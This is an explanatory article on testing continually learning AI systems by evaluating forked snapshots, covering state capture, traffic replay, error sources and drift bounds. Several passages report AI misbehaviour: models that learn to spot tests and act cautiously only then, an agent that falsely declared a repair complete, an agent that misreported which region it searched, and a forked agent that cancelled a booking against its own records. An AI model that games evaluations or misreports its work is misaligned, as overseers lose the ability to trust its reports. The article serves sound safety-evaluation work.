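# Evaluating forked snapshots of a continually learning model

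## Why a model that keeps learning is tested through copies

Some AI systems keep learning from use after release. One way to test them is to evaluate forked snapshots. The developer saves the state of the running system, starts a second system from that state, and tests the second system while the original keeps serving users and learning. The saved state is called a snapshot. The second system is called a fork, a software engineering term for a copy that develops separately from its source. The original is called the live system.

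Ordinary AI testing doesn't need forked copies because the model stops changing before it is tested. The developer of a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, usually trains it, freezes it, evaluates it and then releases it. Freezing means that training stops and that nothing users type alters the model itself. An evaluation is a set of tests of what the model can do (write working malware, say) and of what it tends to do (refuse when someone asks for malware). Fazl Barez points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) that these evaluations depend heavily on the freeze. A government institute that tests a model before release tests the same fixed model that the public will use, so its findings hold until the developer ships a new version, which the institute can then test.

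If a test result for a frozen model was right on the day of the test, it is still right three months later because the model has not changed, though freezing the model does not fix a poor test.

### How a test result goes out of date

Barez gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Normally, users work with a frozen CodeBot for months while the developer collects their feedback, trains a new version, evaluates it and swaps it in. Under continual learning, CodeBot's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its behaviour) change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion, so by month six it differs from the version the evaluators saw.

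Suppose the evaluators found before release that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security holes, and writes secure code by default. Barez describes how each finding could stop being true without anyone intending it. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with CodeBot for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users push back when it refuses, and many of them are honest professionals who are pleased when it gives in. If user satisfaction drives the updates, CodeBot refuses less and less. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a test and behave more cautiously when it sees them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and where it occurs, a new test no longer measures everyday behaviour.

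CodeBot is a thought experiment. Barez says an evaluation has a "half-life" but gives no number for it, or for how quickly any of this would happen. The nearest evidence comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen data. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, slides from February 2026, Stephanie Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless and widely used datasets can weaken a model's safety training. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes a model that mentioned goblins more often after being rewarded for a "Nerdy" conversational personality. In both cases, somebody selected the data and ran the training deliberately. Updating can therefore have side effects, but these cases don't establish how quickly they would appear in a system that learns from ordinary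 traffic.

### Where the learning is stored

A developer has to copy whichever parts of the system store what it has learned. In a neural network, units are joined by connections, and each connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that training adjusts these weights and that a snapshot of the current weights captures what the model knows. Engineers call a saved set of weights a checkpoint.

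A model reads from a context window, which holds the conversation so far and any documents or tool results. A session is all the turns that share one context window. Many products add a memory store, a set of notes or files outside the model that the system can write to in one session and read in another.

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning into three levels accordingly:

- **In-context learning.** Information builds up over the turns of a session and affects later replies. It is gone when the session ends.
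- **Storage-based learning.** The system writes to an external store and reads it back in later turns or sessions. The weights stay as they were.
- **Parameter-based learning.** Experience after release changes the weights or other parameters of the system, and the change persists across sessions.

One system can combine all three. In January, Barez, who is also a co-author of the position paper, had used the term only for changes to weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document from a store but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good reason to worry more about weights, but the wider definition is more useful for testing because notes alone can change what a system does.

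In an experiment that Anthropic published on 6 November 2026, its Claude models played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), Claude wrote that a building stood on the east side of a mountain, when it stood near the cave entrance on the west. Because of that note, Claude thought it was already past the cave whenever it left the building. It fell from the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond. The researchers then used a process they call dreaming on the same folder. In this process, the model compares its notes with the verbatim log of the session. Claude corrected the entry, went straight back into the cave and reached the city in just under two thousand steps. The two runs differed by a single line of text in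 the folder, so a test on a copy of the weights alone would have included neither the mistake nor the correction.

Pacchiardi and colleagues give a notation that covers all the levels at once. After turn t of session s the system has an internal state z(s,t), which may include earlier inputs and outputs, memories, weights and other settings. At each turn the system receives an input x(s,t), produces an output y(s,t) and gets some feedback r(s,t) from its environment, and an update rule uses these to move the state on. If someone now sends the input x, the system draws its reply at random from a distribution

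p(· | z(s,t), x),

which reads: the probability of each possible output, given the current state and the input. In a frozen system z(s,t) equals the starting state z(0,0) at every turn, so the distribution depends on x alone. In a learning system the same question can have different likely answers on Monday and on Friday.

The state z is too large to evaluate directly and has no common format across systems. The paper therefore uses a behavioural profile b(s,t), a much shorter description of the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). This approach is modelled on psychology, which describes people by fairly stable traits instead of by their genes and life histories. Evaluations estimate this profile, but it leaves out details that can affect behaviour. For example, two systems with the same general tendencies can behave differently because one has memorised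 a customer's billing record or has permission to use a tool that the other lacks. A fork therefore has to copy the full state z to preserve these details.

As of late November 2026, in-context and storage-based learning are in everyday use in chat products and agents. Learning in the weights is much rarer. S&P Global (2026) stated in February that most deployed generative systems do not update their weights while in use, and that much of what people describe as learning is a response to material in the prompt. The clearest exception is Composer, Cursor's coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reported in March that retraining on users' responses yields a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. The start-up Trajectory sells a similar service, retraining customers' openly available models on feedback from use. Inc. Russia lists the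 legal AI firm Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia among Trajectory's clients. An earlier press report, *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup*, put Trajectory's retraining interval at one week, with the models static in between. Whether such loops count as parameter-based continual learning is arguable, since Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new version releases from their definition. They belong here at least as a borderline case because they repeatedly retrain the model on experience from use.

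Other work on learning in the weights remains research. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) presents a method developed at Google in which a model alternates between holding new information in short-term components and pausing input to move that information into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treated the method as not yet shipped in November. In a preprint from the same month, an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) noted that each session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

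Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes the slow uptake largely to trust. Before teams let a deployed model alter itself, they want to know how to handle poisoned data, test for lost abilities and undo a bad update. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel says the laboratories are betting in part that weight updates may prove unnecessary if a context window can hold six months of work experience. Even if they are right, developers would still need snapshots, but they would be copying text and files, which are easier to read than weights.

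### Why not test the live system

Evaluators test a continually learning model through forked copies because a learning system can learn from its tests, and whatever a fork learns stays in the fork. Sending occasional test questions to the live system would be simpler, but Chan warns that a model that repeatedly meets the same evaluations may overfit to them, especially where the feedback is implicit and the test becomes part of the learning signal. Barez likewise warns that a model could learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. Tests on the live system also enter the deployment stream, the sequence of inputs, outputs, tool results and feedback from which it learns. An evaluator who sends a thousand attempts to extract malware adds a thousand such conversations to that stream, and if all users share one set of weights, any resulting change in the model affects all of them.

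Measurement is another reason to test copies. Replies are random draws, so an evaluator has to ask many times and count the results to measure a tendency. In the notation above, this means taking many draws from p(· | z, x) with z fixed. If the live system updates itself between the hundredth question and the thousandth, the count mixes results from several systems. A frozen fork, which is a fork with its learning switched off, keeps z fixed. Evaluators can run hundreds of frozen forks side by side, or give two forks different instructions and attribute the difference in their replies to the instructions. They can also repeat a surprising result from the same starting point, which may be impossible once the live system has changed.

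Some tests are also too dangerous to run on the live system, where the passwords and files are real. To find out whether an agent would misuse a password it has memorised, or delete files to hide an error, the evaluator has to give it the opportunity. The evaluator can do this with a fork in a sandbox, a closed environment cut off from outside systems, using imitation passwords and files.

A developer could instead monitor the live system with automatic filters on its inputs and outputs. Filters take little enough compute to run all the time, and Chan lists them among the techniques that may still work for models that keep learning. But they cover only what users happen to ask, while an evaluator can ask a fork questions that no user has asked yet. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that developers calibrate these monitors on the released model, so a monitor may raise false alarms about things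 the system has since learned to handle and miss kinds of failure that did not exist at release.

Another substitute is to build a long artificial history in the laboratory and test the model with it before release. This avoids copying anything from users, but a convincing history is hard to build because the entries in a real memory store, which a fork copies intact, depend on one another. For example, a note from March might record the failure of a plan from February that was based on something a customer said in January.

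A few researchers advocate interval testing, though their proposals differ. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a sandbox in which evaluators would suspend a system's learning at regular intervals to test it. Their sandbox runs before release, on histories generated for the purpose, whereas forking the live system applies the same step to histories that real users have made. Barez suggests limiting how far a deployed model may move from its evaluated state and automatically re-evaluating it once it passes that limit. In medicine, Vokinger and colleagues had already argued for standardised tests of devices as they continue to learn.

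The main objection to repeated testing is cost. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that testing after every update is infeasible where updates are frequent and differ by user, and Chan says current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, which produces 720,000 new states a day. Testing each model once a week would still require 500 rounds a week, which is a lot if each round involves expert red-teamers (people who try to provoke bad behaviour). A developer facing that expense may well test once, without any realistic history, and hope that the result carries over. Testing at longer intervals also saves money, but the developer must then rely on each result for longer while the model keeps changing.

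### Four parts of the error

The transfer error of a forked evaluation is the difference between the fork's evaluation result and what is true of the live system when someone uses that result. This error has four parts.

*Incomplete copying* arises when the fork lacks some of the live system's state, such as a notes folder, a search index or a tool permission. *An unrealistic test environment* makes even a perfect copy behave differently, for instance because the simulated users are too polite or the model recognises that it is being tested. Jackson and colleagues note that the computer a coding model works on is much easier to simulate than the person using it. *Drift* is the change in the live system's behavioural profile since the snapshot. *Sampling error* comes from asking a finite number of questions of a system whose answers vary randomly.

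An invented case shows how they add up. A developer forks a system on Monday and sends the fork 1,000 harmful requests. It complies with 20 of them, so the measured rate is 2%. A week later the live system complies with 5% of such requests from real users. The gap is three percentage points, and someone who could see every hidden quantity might split it like this:

| Quantity | Compliance rate | Step, in points | Part of the error |
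|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on the fork | 2.0% | | |
| Fork's true rate in the same test | 2.4% | 0.4 | Sampling error |
| Fork's rate with real users and tools | 3.4% | 1.0 | Unrealistic test environment |
| Live system at the moment of copying | 3.9% | 0.5 | Incomplete copying |
| Live system a week later | 5.0% | 1.1 | Drift |

The steps add up to the whole gap because each row starts where the row above ended. Their sizes depend somewhat on the order of the rows. For example, a missing memory may make no difference in an artificial test but a large one among real users, and the choice of which heading to count that difference under is then partly a matter of taste.

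Asking more questions reduces only sampling error. If the expected rate in the test is 2.4%, a thousand requests produce 24 compliant replies on average, give or take about five, so a count of 20 is unremarkable. Ten times as many requests would probably have brought the estimate close to 2.4%, and the developer would have been more confident in a figure less than half the true rate.

The parts can also have opposite signs and cancel out. Suppose that in the same week users had taught the system to be cautious, and drift had lowered its rate by 1.9 points instead of raising it by 1.1. The live system's rate would then be exactly 2.0%, the same as in Monday's test. But the copy would still be incomplete and the test environment still too easy, so the next snapshot could be wrong by several points even though this one matched.

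## How a forked evaluation is carried out

Because errors can cancel out in the final figure, a developer has to limit each one where it arises, whether in copying the system or in choosing the traffic and tools for the tests. Research groups use different parts of the procedure, which in full has nine steps:

1. Capture the state. Wait until the live system is between actions, then save everything that affects how it behaves or learns.
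2. Restore the saved state in a sandbox, with imitations of the outside services that the system normally uses.
3. Check the restoration against the live system's records.
4. Decide whether the fork learns. Switch updates off for a frozen fork and leave them on for a learning fork.
5. Supply a stream of traffic, which may come from recordings, simulated users or the evaluators themselves.
6. Run the tests, each of them many times. Suspend a learning fork's learning first.
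7. Reset the fork to its saved state, so that one test cannot affect the next.
8. Record the results together with the transcripts, the settings and the identity of the snapshot.
9. Repeat from step 1 at the next interval, with the same tests.

### What to capture

| Item | What it holds | What goes wrong in a fork without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training adjusts | The fork runs a different model, perhaps the original release |
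| Optimizer state | Running averages that steer each training step | The fork's next updates differ from the live system's |
| Replay buffer | Past experience that training mixes with new experience | The fork learns from recent traffic only and may lose older abilities sooner |
| Memory store | Notes, skills and user profiles | The fork lacks what the live system has learned, including its mistakes |
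| Retrieval index | The search structure that picks notes or documents for a query | The fork has the right notes but finds the wrong ones |
| Context | The text of sessions under way | The fork cannot continue a conversation or a half-finished task |
| Random seeds | Starting values for random draws | Evaluators cannot repeat a surprising run |
| Model-serving settings | Sampling settings, numerical precision, hardware, batch size | The same weights produce different replies |
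| Tool and file state | Databases, installed programs, running services, files | The fork repeats finished work or fails where the live system would succeed |
| Permissions | What the system may read, change or spend | The fork cannot take a harmful action that is open to the live system |

A frozen fork can do without the optimizer state and the replay buffer because it makes no updates. A learning fork needs both. One common training method updates the weights θ in two lines:

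m(k+1) = μ·m(k) + g(k)

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η(k)·m(k+1)

Here g(k) is the gradient, the direction of change computed from the latest batch of experience. The momentum m(k) is a running total of earlier gradients, μ is a number below 1 that makes older gradients count less, and η(k) is the learning rate, which sets the step size. If the developer copies θ(k) but not m(k), the fork starts with zero momentum and its first step lacks the term η(k)·μ·m(k). The fork and the live system will have different weights after one update, even if both learned from the same batch.

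Mitra (2026), in *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, measured the effect of this omission by interrupting and resuming the training of a small language model. When Mitra restored the full state, including the position in the schedule that lowers the learning rate over time, the result matched an uninterrupted run. Discarding the optimizer state raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.76 points when interruptions were short and frequent and by 0.32 when they were long, from a baseline of about 24.9. These increases are modest, but perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so it could rise only slightly even if the model changed in how often it refuses harmful requests.

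The replay buffer matters for similar reasons. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the buffer breaks up runs of similar experience, helps prevent forgetting, and keeps rare old cases that the system would otherwise stop seeing (*Endpoint Replay*, 2026).

A model's memory may be stored in several places. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, counts memory records, skills, profile entries, indices of past sessions and saved files as state that lasts from one session to the next. The retrieval index needs its own check because a rebuilt index can rank the same notes differently. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes a record format for agents at Oracle that stores the identifiers of the passages an agent retrieved. With such a record, a developer can send the same queries to the fork and check whether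 it retrieves the same passages.

Serving settings are easy to overlook, but they can change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs often differed across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, even when models were set to always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Rounding errors were enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranked first, and everything after that token could then change too. Higher numerical precision made the outputs much more repeatable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that a server processes several users' requests together, so the other requests in a batch can also affect the rounding. A fork in a sandbox doesn't share its batches with the live system's users, so even a perfect copy may not reproduce a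 logged reply word for word.

The developer also has to capture these items at the same moment. If the order database is saved at noon and the notes at ten past, the fork may hold a note about a refund that its database doesn't contain. *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for saving agents' sandboxes, avoids this by saving files and the state of running programs together while the agent waits for the model's next reply. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a method that uses fewer resources by saving only designated folders and rebuilding the rest from a standard image. It works only if every action runs as a fresh process and no later action relies on a background service, open network connection or interactive session. When an agent doesn't meet this condition, the controller keeps the original sandbox running instead.

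### When a copy of the code is not enough

An October 2026 experiment with coding agents suggests how much an incomplete copy can matter. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) compared three ways of resuming a half-finished repair job. Part of the agent's progress was in a database outside the code repository, where Git tracks changes to files. The researchers saved the machine's state partway through the job and gave new agents up to 200,000 tokens each to finish it.

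Agents succeeded in 0 of 5 attempts when they started from scratch, and in 0 of 5 when they received the saved code changes but not the database. With the whole sandbox restored, they succeeded in 4 of 5, using between 21,000 and 41,000 tokens. In the one failure, the agent read the remaining database change, started the server and declared the job complete without applying the change.

Graviet and Shah designed the task so that the final check required the database, so the result shows what can go wrong but not how often. On a different task, where the progress was in files, starting from the code changes or from replayed commands worked on all four attempts. Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose sandboxes the study used, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed. Still, many working agents keep part of their progress in databases and running services, and a developer who copies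 only files under version control would miss it.

The experiment concerns the state of the environment. Every agent used Claude Haiku 4.5 with unchanged weights, so the result of 4 out of 5 does not measure how faithfully a developer can copy a model that has been learning through updates to its weights.

It does indicate what happens without the context. The new agents received the old agent's machine but not its conversation, so they had to work out what it had been doing. Graviet and Shah inspected one attempt that used roughly 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, whereas a successful attempt from scratch needed about 90,000 over 11. This extra work was one reason fresh attempts solved 17 of 25 and attempts branched from snapshots solved 6 on five other tasks with equal token budgets. A fork for evaluation should therefore include the open session as well as the machine.

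### Restoring the copy safely

A developer can run hundreds of forks without storing a full copy of the files for each one. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) proposes an operating-system feature that starts several branches from one frozen set of files, stores only what each branch changes, and keeps those changes within the branch. But restoring a snapshot cannot unsend an email that a fork has already sent, a limit that *ACRFence* (2026) describes for agents generally. The developer therefore has to replace real services with imitations before the fork takes its first action.

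Good security practice conflicts with faithful copying of permissions. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, a fork discards pending actions and removes expired or limited-use permissions. This is sensible for a fork that will do real work, but it removes something worth testing in an evaluation. If the live agent holds a one-time permission to issue a £5,000 refund, the evaluator wants to know what the agent would do with it. The fork should get an imitation permission that works only on the imitation payment service.

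### Frozen forks and learning forks

A frozen fork helps evaluators find out what the live system is like now. *EvoDisco* (2026), a study of agents with evolving memories, gives a workable definition of "frozen" for systems that learn through storage. The agent can still retrieve from its memory but cannot write to it or reorganise it. An evaluator who also switched off retrieval would be testing a system that no user meets. If the system also learns by updating its weights, the developer has to stop training too.

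Freezing leaves in-context learning on because the model needs to use earlier turns to hold a conversation. A frozen fork can therefore change during a long test, so step 7 resets it afterwards. The freeze may also be incomplete. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) checks for updates by computing a digest, a short fingerprint of the agent's declared learning state, before and after each turn. A changed digest means that something wrote to that state, but even if the digest stays the same, the agent may still have left useful information in an ordinary file or in its context. Restoring the whole sandbox after each test removes this information even if no one has found it.

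Several groups already test frozen forks at intervals, though on benchmark tasks rather than live users' histories. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) test trading agents before any learning and after each of five opportunities to learn. Each test uses a read-only copy of the agent's memory or skills, on tasks that never feed back into its learning. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) uses the same arrangement and reserves the test tasks before the learning stream begins. *ManimAgent* (2026) tests copies of an agent's memory at 0, 50, 100 and 200 entries on a fixed set of tasks. Fixed tasks matter because an agent's score on its ordinary work can rise just from later jobs being easier.

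A learning fork helps answer where the system is heading. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *SEAGym*, write one step of learning as

H(t+1) = U(H(t), B(t), T(t), F(t)),

where H is everything about the agent that can change, B is a batch of tasks, T is the record of the agent's attempts at them, F is the feedback it gets, and U is the rule that turns all this into an update. In their systems the underlying model is fixed and H covers prompts, memories, tools and the like. For a system that trains its weights, H would include those too. A frozen fork needs a correct copy of the fixed model and of H(t). A learning fork also needs the same update rule U as the live system, down to the instructions that tell the model what to write in its notes, and it needs tasks and feedback resembling those that the live system will meet.

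To test a learning fork, the evaluator pauses it, saves it and runs the tests on frozen copies, so that the fork doesn't learn from the tests. The result describes one way the model could develop. Running several learning forks from the same snapshot, each with different traffic, gives a range of possible results.

### Where the traffic comes from

The simplest source of input for the fork is a recording. In verbatim replay, the fork receives a fixed stream of recorded conversations, including the live system's original replies, tool results and feedback. Evaluators can use it to rebuild the context of a real session in a frozen fork before asking a test question, or to give a learning fork the same experience that the live system had.

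A fork trained on a recording of the original model's experience may not learn the same things. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model that first learned mathematics from scores on its own answers. The researchers then trained another copy on the recorded answers. With the original update rule, the gap between the copy's output probabilities and those of the original run grew by several orders of magnitude, and the copy's performance on a mathematics test collapsed. This happened because the rule includes a term that pushes the model away from whichever system generated the answers. The push cancels out while a model trains on its own answers, but small numerical differences soon make the copy a slightly different model. Replay by maximum likelihood, a rule without that term, followed the original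 run closely. A developer who plans to replay traffic into a learning fork can test for this problem by replaying last week's recording into last week's snapshot and comparing the result with today's snapshot.

In replay with regenerated replies, the fork writes its own replies to recorded user messages. This is useful for a single turn, where the fork writes only the next reply in a recorded conversation. Over a longer exchange, the user's next message responds to something the live system said and the fork may not have. Recorded feedback has the same problem, since a customer's thumbs-up was given to a different reply. If the fork keeps learning during the replay, these mismatches can bias what it learns. OpenAI has tested a replay pipeline on production conversations.

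Evaluators must also decide how to handle the fork's tool calls. Vispute and Kadam distinguish a mock replay, in which a new model or prompt reasons about the recorded tool outputs, from a live replay, which calls the real systems again and may get different results because the world has changed. Mock replay is safe and repeatable until the fork makes a call that isn't in the recording. An imitation tool with its own database can respond to any call but takes more work to build. Vispute and Kadam also recommend recording tool calls with separate software that the agent cannot alter. In their deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its call had gone to Ashburn. A stream built from the agent's account would have reproduced that error.

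With simulated users, a second model plays the customer and responds to the fork. The developer fixes the customer's goal, background and starting records, but not the course of the conversation. This removes the mismatch between the fork's replies and the customer's follow-ups, but the simulated customer may not behave like a real one.

The trajectory elicitation sandbox proposed by Pacchiardi and colleagues relies on reactive and evaluator-written input more than on recordings. It would run a learning system through many sessions in parallel, with three possible sources of input:

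- Evaluators prescribe the inputs, which lets them test chosen conditions and attack the system deliberately.
- Emulated users and surroundings react to the system's outputs.
- The system chooses its own next input, for example by deciding which tool to call or what to explore.

Feedback could come from fixed rules, emulated human judgements or the system's own reflection on its work. After each round, the system updates itself through its usual mechanisms. At regular intervals, the sandbox suspends learning and runs capability and propensity tests to track how the system's behavioural profile changes.

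Each source of inputs suits a different question. Prescribed inputs show what a determined attacker could teach the system, while inputs from emulated users come closer to showing how it drifts in ordinary use. Self-chosen inputs matter most for agents that work alone, though Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such an agent might explore differently once it recognises that it is being evaluated. They report no results from such a sandbox, but its design would allow a developer to start it with a snapshot of a live system instead of a new release.

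### Branching from a saved conversation

Simulated conversations use a lot of compute, partly because they repeat the same opening. A customer-service agent may greet the user and verify an account in each of a hundred conversations before they diverge. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes a method called DIVERT that avoids this repetition by saving the state before every user turn. The saved state consists of the dialogue, the agent's working notes, the simulated user, the tools' database, the random seed and a record of whose turn comes next.

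After a conversation ends, a language model picks the user turn at which a different message would most change what the agent does. It writes three alternative messages with the same purpose, and the software selects the one least similar in meaning to the original. The evaluator then restores the state from just before that turn, inserts the new message and lets the conversation continue. In one example, the agent correctly declined to cancel a flight booking in the original conversation. In the forked conversation, the customer gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the booking although its own records showed no insurance.

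Nakash and colleagues compared twelve full conversations per task with eight full conversations and four branches, using simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Branching raised failures found per 100,000 tokens from 13.6 to 16.2, and the number of tasks with at least one failure from 78 to 81. When they branched without writing a new message, they found failures in 75 tasks, so most of the wider coverage came from the altered messages.

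These failures can't be used to estimate a failure rate for real customers, because the method picks the turns and messages most likely to cause trouble. Estimating that rate takes a sample of ordinary traffic, so branching is best suited to finding out how a snapshot fails. The simulated customers were also imperfect. In the airline tests, a model acting as judge found that about 25% of the branched messages and 28% of the simulator's original messages missed the purpose of the task.

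### Comparisons that test the copy

Before comparing this week's snapshot with last week's, evaluators need to know how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. They can measure this by running the same tests on two frozen forks of one snapshot. Any difference comes from random sampling, serving conditions or a fault in the set-up. If the two forks comply with 2% and 4% of harmful requests, a rise from 3% to 4% between weeks is weak evidence that the model changed.

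Comparing two identical forks won't reveal an error they share, so the evaluator also compares the fork with the live system's logs from the same hour. The fork receives the opening messages of real conversations from just after the snapshot, and the evaluator compares its first replies with the logged ones. Opening messages work best because they don't depend on anything the system has said in that session. The period covered should be short enough that the live system has learned little since the snapshot. Exact wording will differ, so the comparison should use counts, such as how often each system refuses, calls a given tool or offers a refund. A large difference in these counts suggests that the copy is incomplete or that the serving settings differ.

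A third comparison tests whether saving and restoring a fork changes it. The evaluator runs the tests on a fork, saves it, shuts it down, restores it and runs the tests again. If the results change, saving and restoring has lost or altered something. An item already missing from the first copy is absent in both runs, so only the comparison with the live logs can detect it.

For systems with a memory store, Lin and colleagues add a run with the memory switched off. The difference between the scores with the memory on and off measures how much the stored experience contributes to the behaviour. They also test an agent that goes through the same stream without learning. For a deployed system, the developer can get a similar baseline by keeping a copy of the original release and running every round of tests on it.

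### Two weeks of an invented support agent

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support agent that writes notes after each conversation and consults them later. Its weights don't change, so there is no optimizer state or replay buffer to save. At noon on Monday 2 March, the developer saves the notes, their index, the open sessions, the order database, the agent's permissions and the serving settings, including the exact model version. The developer then restores everything in a sandbox with a mock payment service.

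To check the fork, the developer first repeats 50 logged memory searches. The fork returns the same notes as the live system in only 31 of them, because the sandbox had rebuilt the index with a newer version of the search software. After the developer restores the original index, all 50 match. The fork then answers the opening messages of the 180 conversations that customers began between noon and one o'clock. It offers a refund in 37 of its first replies, compared with 34 for the live agent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

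The developer switches off note-writing and starts two frozen forks. Simulated customers bring them 300 ordinary problems, 400 refund requests that break the shop's rules and 200 attempts to obtain another customer's address. The sandbox resets after every conversation. To test the setup, the developer saves and restores fork A, then repeats the refund requests. Fork A grants 14 of them, compared with 12 the first time.

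On 9 March the developer takes another snapshot and repeats the whole procedure:

| Test | 2 March, fork A | 2 March, fork B | 9 March, fork A | 9 March, fork B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems solved, of 300 | 231 | 237 | 246 | 243 |
| Improper refunds granted, of 400 | 12 | 15 | 31 | 27 |
| Addresses disclosed, of 200 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Improper refunds have risen from 27 in 800 (3.4%) to 58 in 800 (7.3%). Forks of the same snapshot differ by three or four refunds. The difference of 31 between the two weeks is more than three times the standard error of about nine. The agent also seems to solve more ordinary problems, 489 of 600 compared with 468, but chance could easily produce that gap. Three disclosed addresses are too few to show a trend, though the developer should read all three transcripts.

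A fork of the second snapshot with its memory switched off grants 13 of the 400 improper refunds, so the notes caused the rise. The developer compares the two sets of notes and finds a new entry instructing the model to refund damaged parcels at once without asking for a photograph. A fork without that entry grants 15.

The developer had also started three learning forks from the first snapshot and run each through 20,000 simulated conversations, about a week's traffic. Frozen copies of these forks had then granted 17, 22 and 34 improper refunds out of 400. This gave the developer some warning that the rate would rise, but the forks gave widely different estimates of how much.

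The developer records the snapshots' digests, the settings, the transcripts and the differences between the two sets of notes, so that a colleague can recompute the figures without rerunning the forks. Then the developer deletes the entry from the live agent's notes. The 7.3% figure no longer describes the live system after this change, so the developer has to rerun the refund test on a new snapshot without waiting for the following Monday.

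## What theory says about predicting a learner from one of its states

The furniture shop's developer knew that the refund figure was out of date because somebody had just deleted a note. Most updates come without such an obvious sign. Without one, the developer has a result from time t and wants to know what it implies about the live system at time t+h, after h more updates.

### When small updates mean small drift

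The easiest case is a model whose behaviour changes gradually with its weights. Let b(θ) be one measured tendency, such as the share of harmful requests that a model with weights θ complies with. Suppose this share changes by at most L for each unit of distance that the weights move. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) If the updates after the snapshot are u(1), u(2) and so on, the weights can't end up farther away than the lengths of all the updates added together, so

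|b(θ(t+h)) − b(θ(t))| ≤ L · ( ‖u(1)‖ + ‖u(2)‖ + … + ‖u(h)‖ ).

The left side is the drift. The length ‖u‖ of an update is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. For example, if L is 4 percentage points per unit and each of 25 updates has length 0.02, the weights move by at most 0.5 units and the share of harmful requests the model complies with changes by at most 2 points. A model that complied with 3% of harmful requests at the snapshot would then comply with at most 5% now.

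This bound is usually pessimistic because updates partly cancel out. In a model with billions of weights, 25 updates in random directions would be almost at right angles to one another, so the net move would be about 0.02 × √25 = 0.1 units instead of 0.5. A developer who has kept both checkpoints can calculate the net distance and multiply that by L instead, which takes far less compute than rerunning the tests.

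The bound holds only if nothing but the weights changes. It does not cover a system that writes notes, where a single corrected line was enough to get Claude past the cave in *Pokémon Red*. L also has to be valid at every weight setting between the snapshot and the later state, and b has to be a probability or an average, since a single yes-or-no answer can flip after a tiny change in the weights. Even when these conditions hold, the bound limits only drift and does not remove errors in the original test, such as those caused by unrealistic customers.

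Finding L for a large network is harder. A developer can nudge the weights in some direction and rerun the tests, but each trial gives only a minimum for L, because behaviour may change faster in one of the billions of directions that nobody tried. A guaranteed maximum can be calculated, but it tends to be too large to be useful. A change in the first layer passes through every later layer, and the calculation has to allow for the largest possible magnification at each one. If each of 50 layers can magnify a change by a factor of at most 1.5, the calculated maximum is 1.5^50, or more than 600 million, though the real network may never come close to that.

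### Sensitive dependence

The drift bound compares the live system with a frozen fork. A learning fork is meant to be more informative, because it should develop as the live system does. It will do so only if two learners that start almost alike and meet almost the same inputs stay almost alike. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this a smoothness assumption and warn that continually learning systems may violate it. In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Weather forecasters, for example, understand the equations well but can't measure the atmosphere precisely enough to predict it far ahead.

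Suppose the fork differs from the live system by a small amount δ at the start, perhaps because of rounding or a missing file. If the difference grows on average by a factor of e^λ per update, it is δ·e^(λh) after h updates. The growth rate λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. The fork remains a useful guide until the difference reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δ·e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the predictability horizon:

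T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

With illustrative values of 0.001 for the initial difference, 0.1 for the tolerance and 0.5 per update for λ, T is ln(100) / 0.5, or about 9 updates. For a model that updates every five hours, that is less than two days. A copy ten times as accurate would extend the horizon only to about 14 updates, because T depends on the logarithm of the initial difference.

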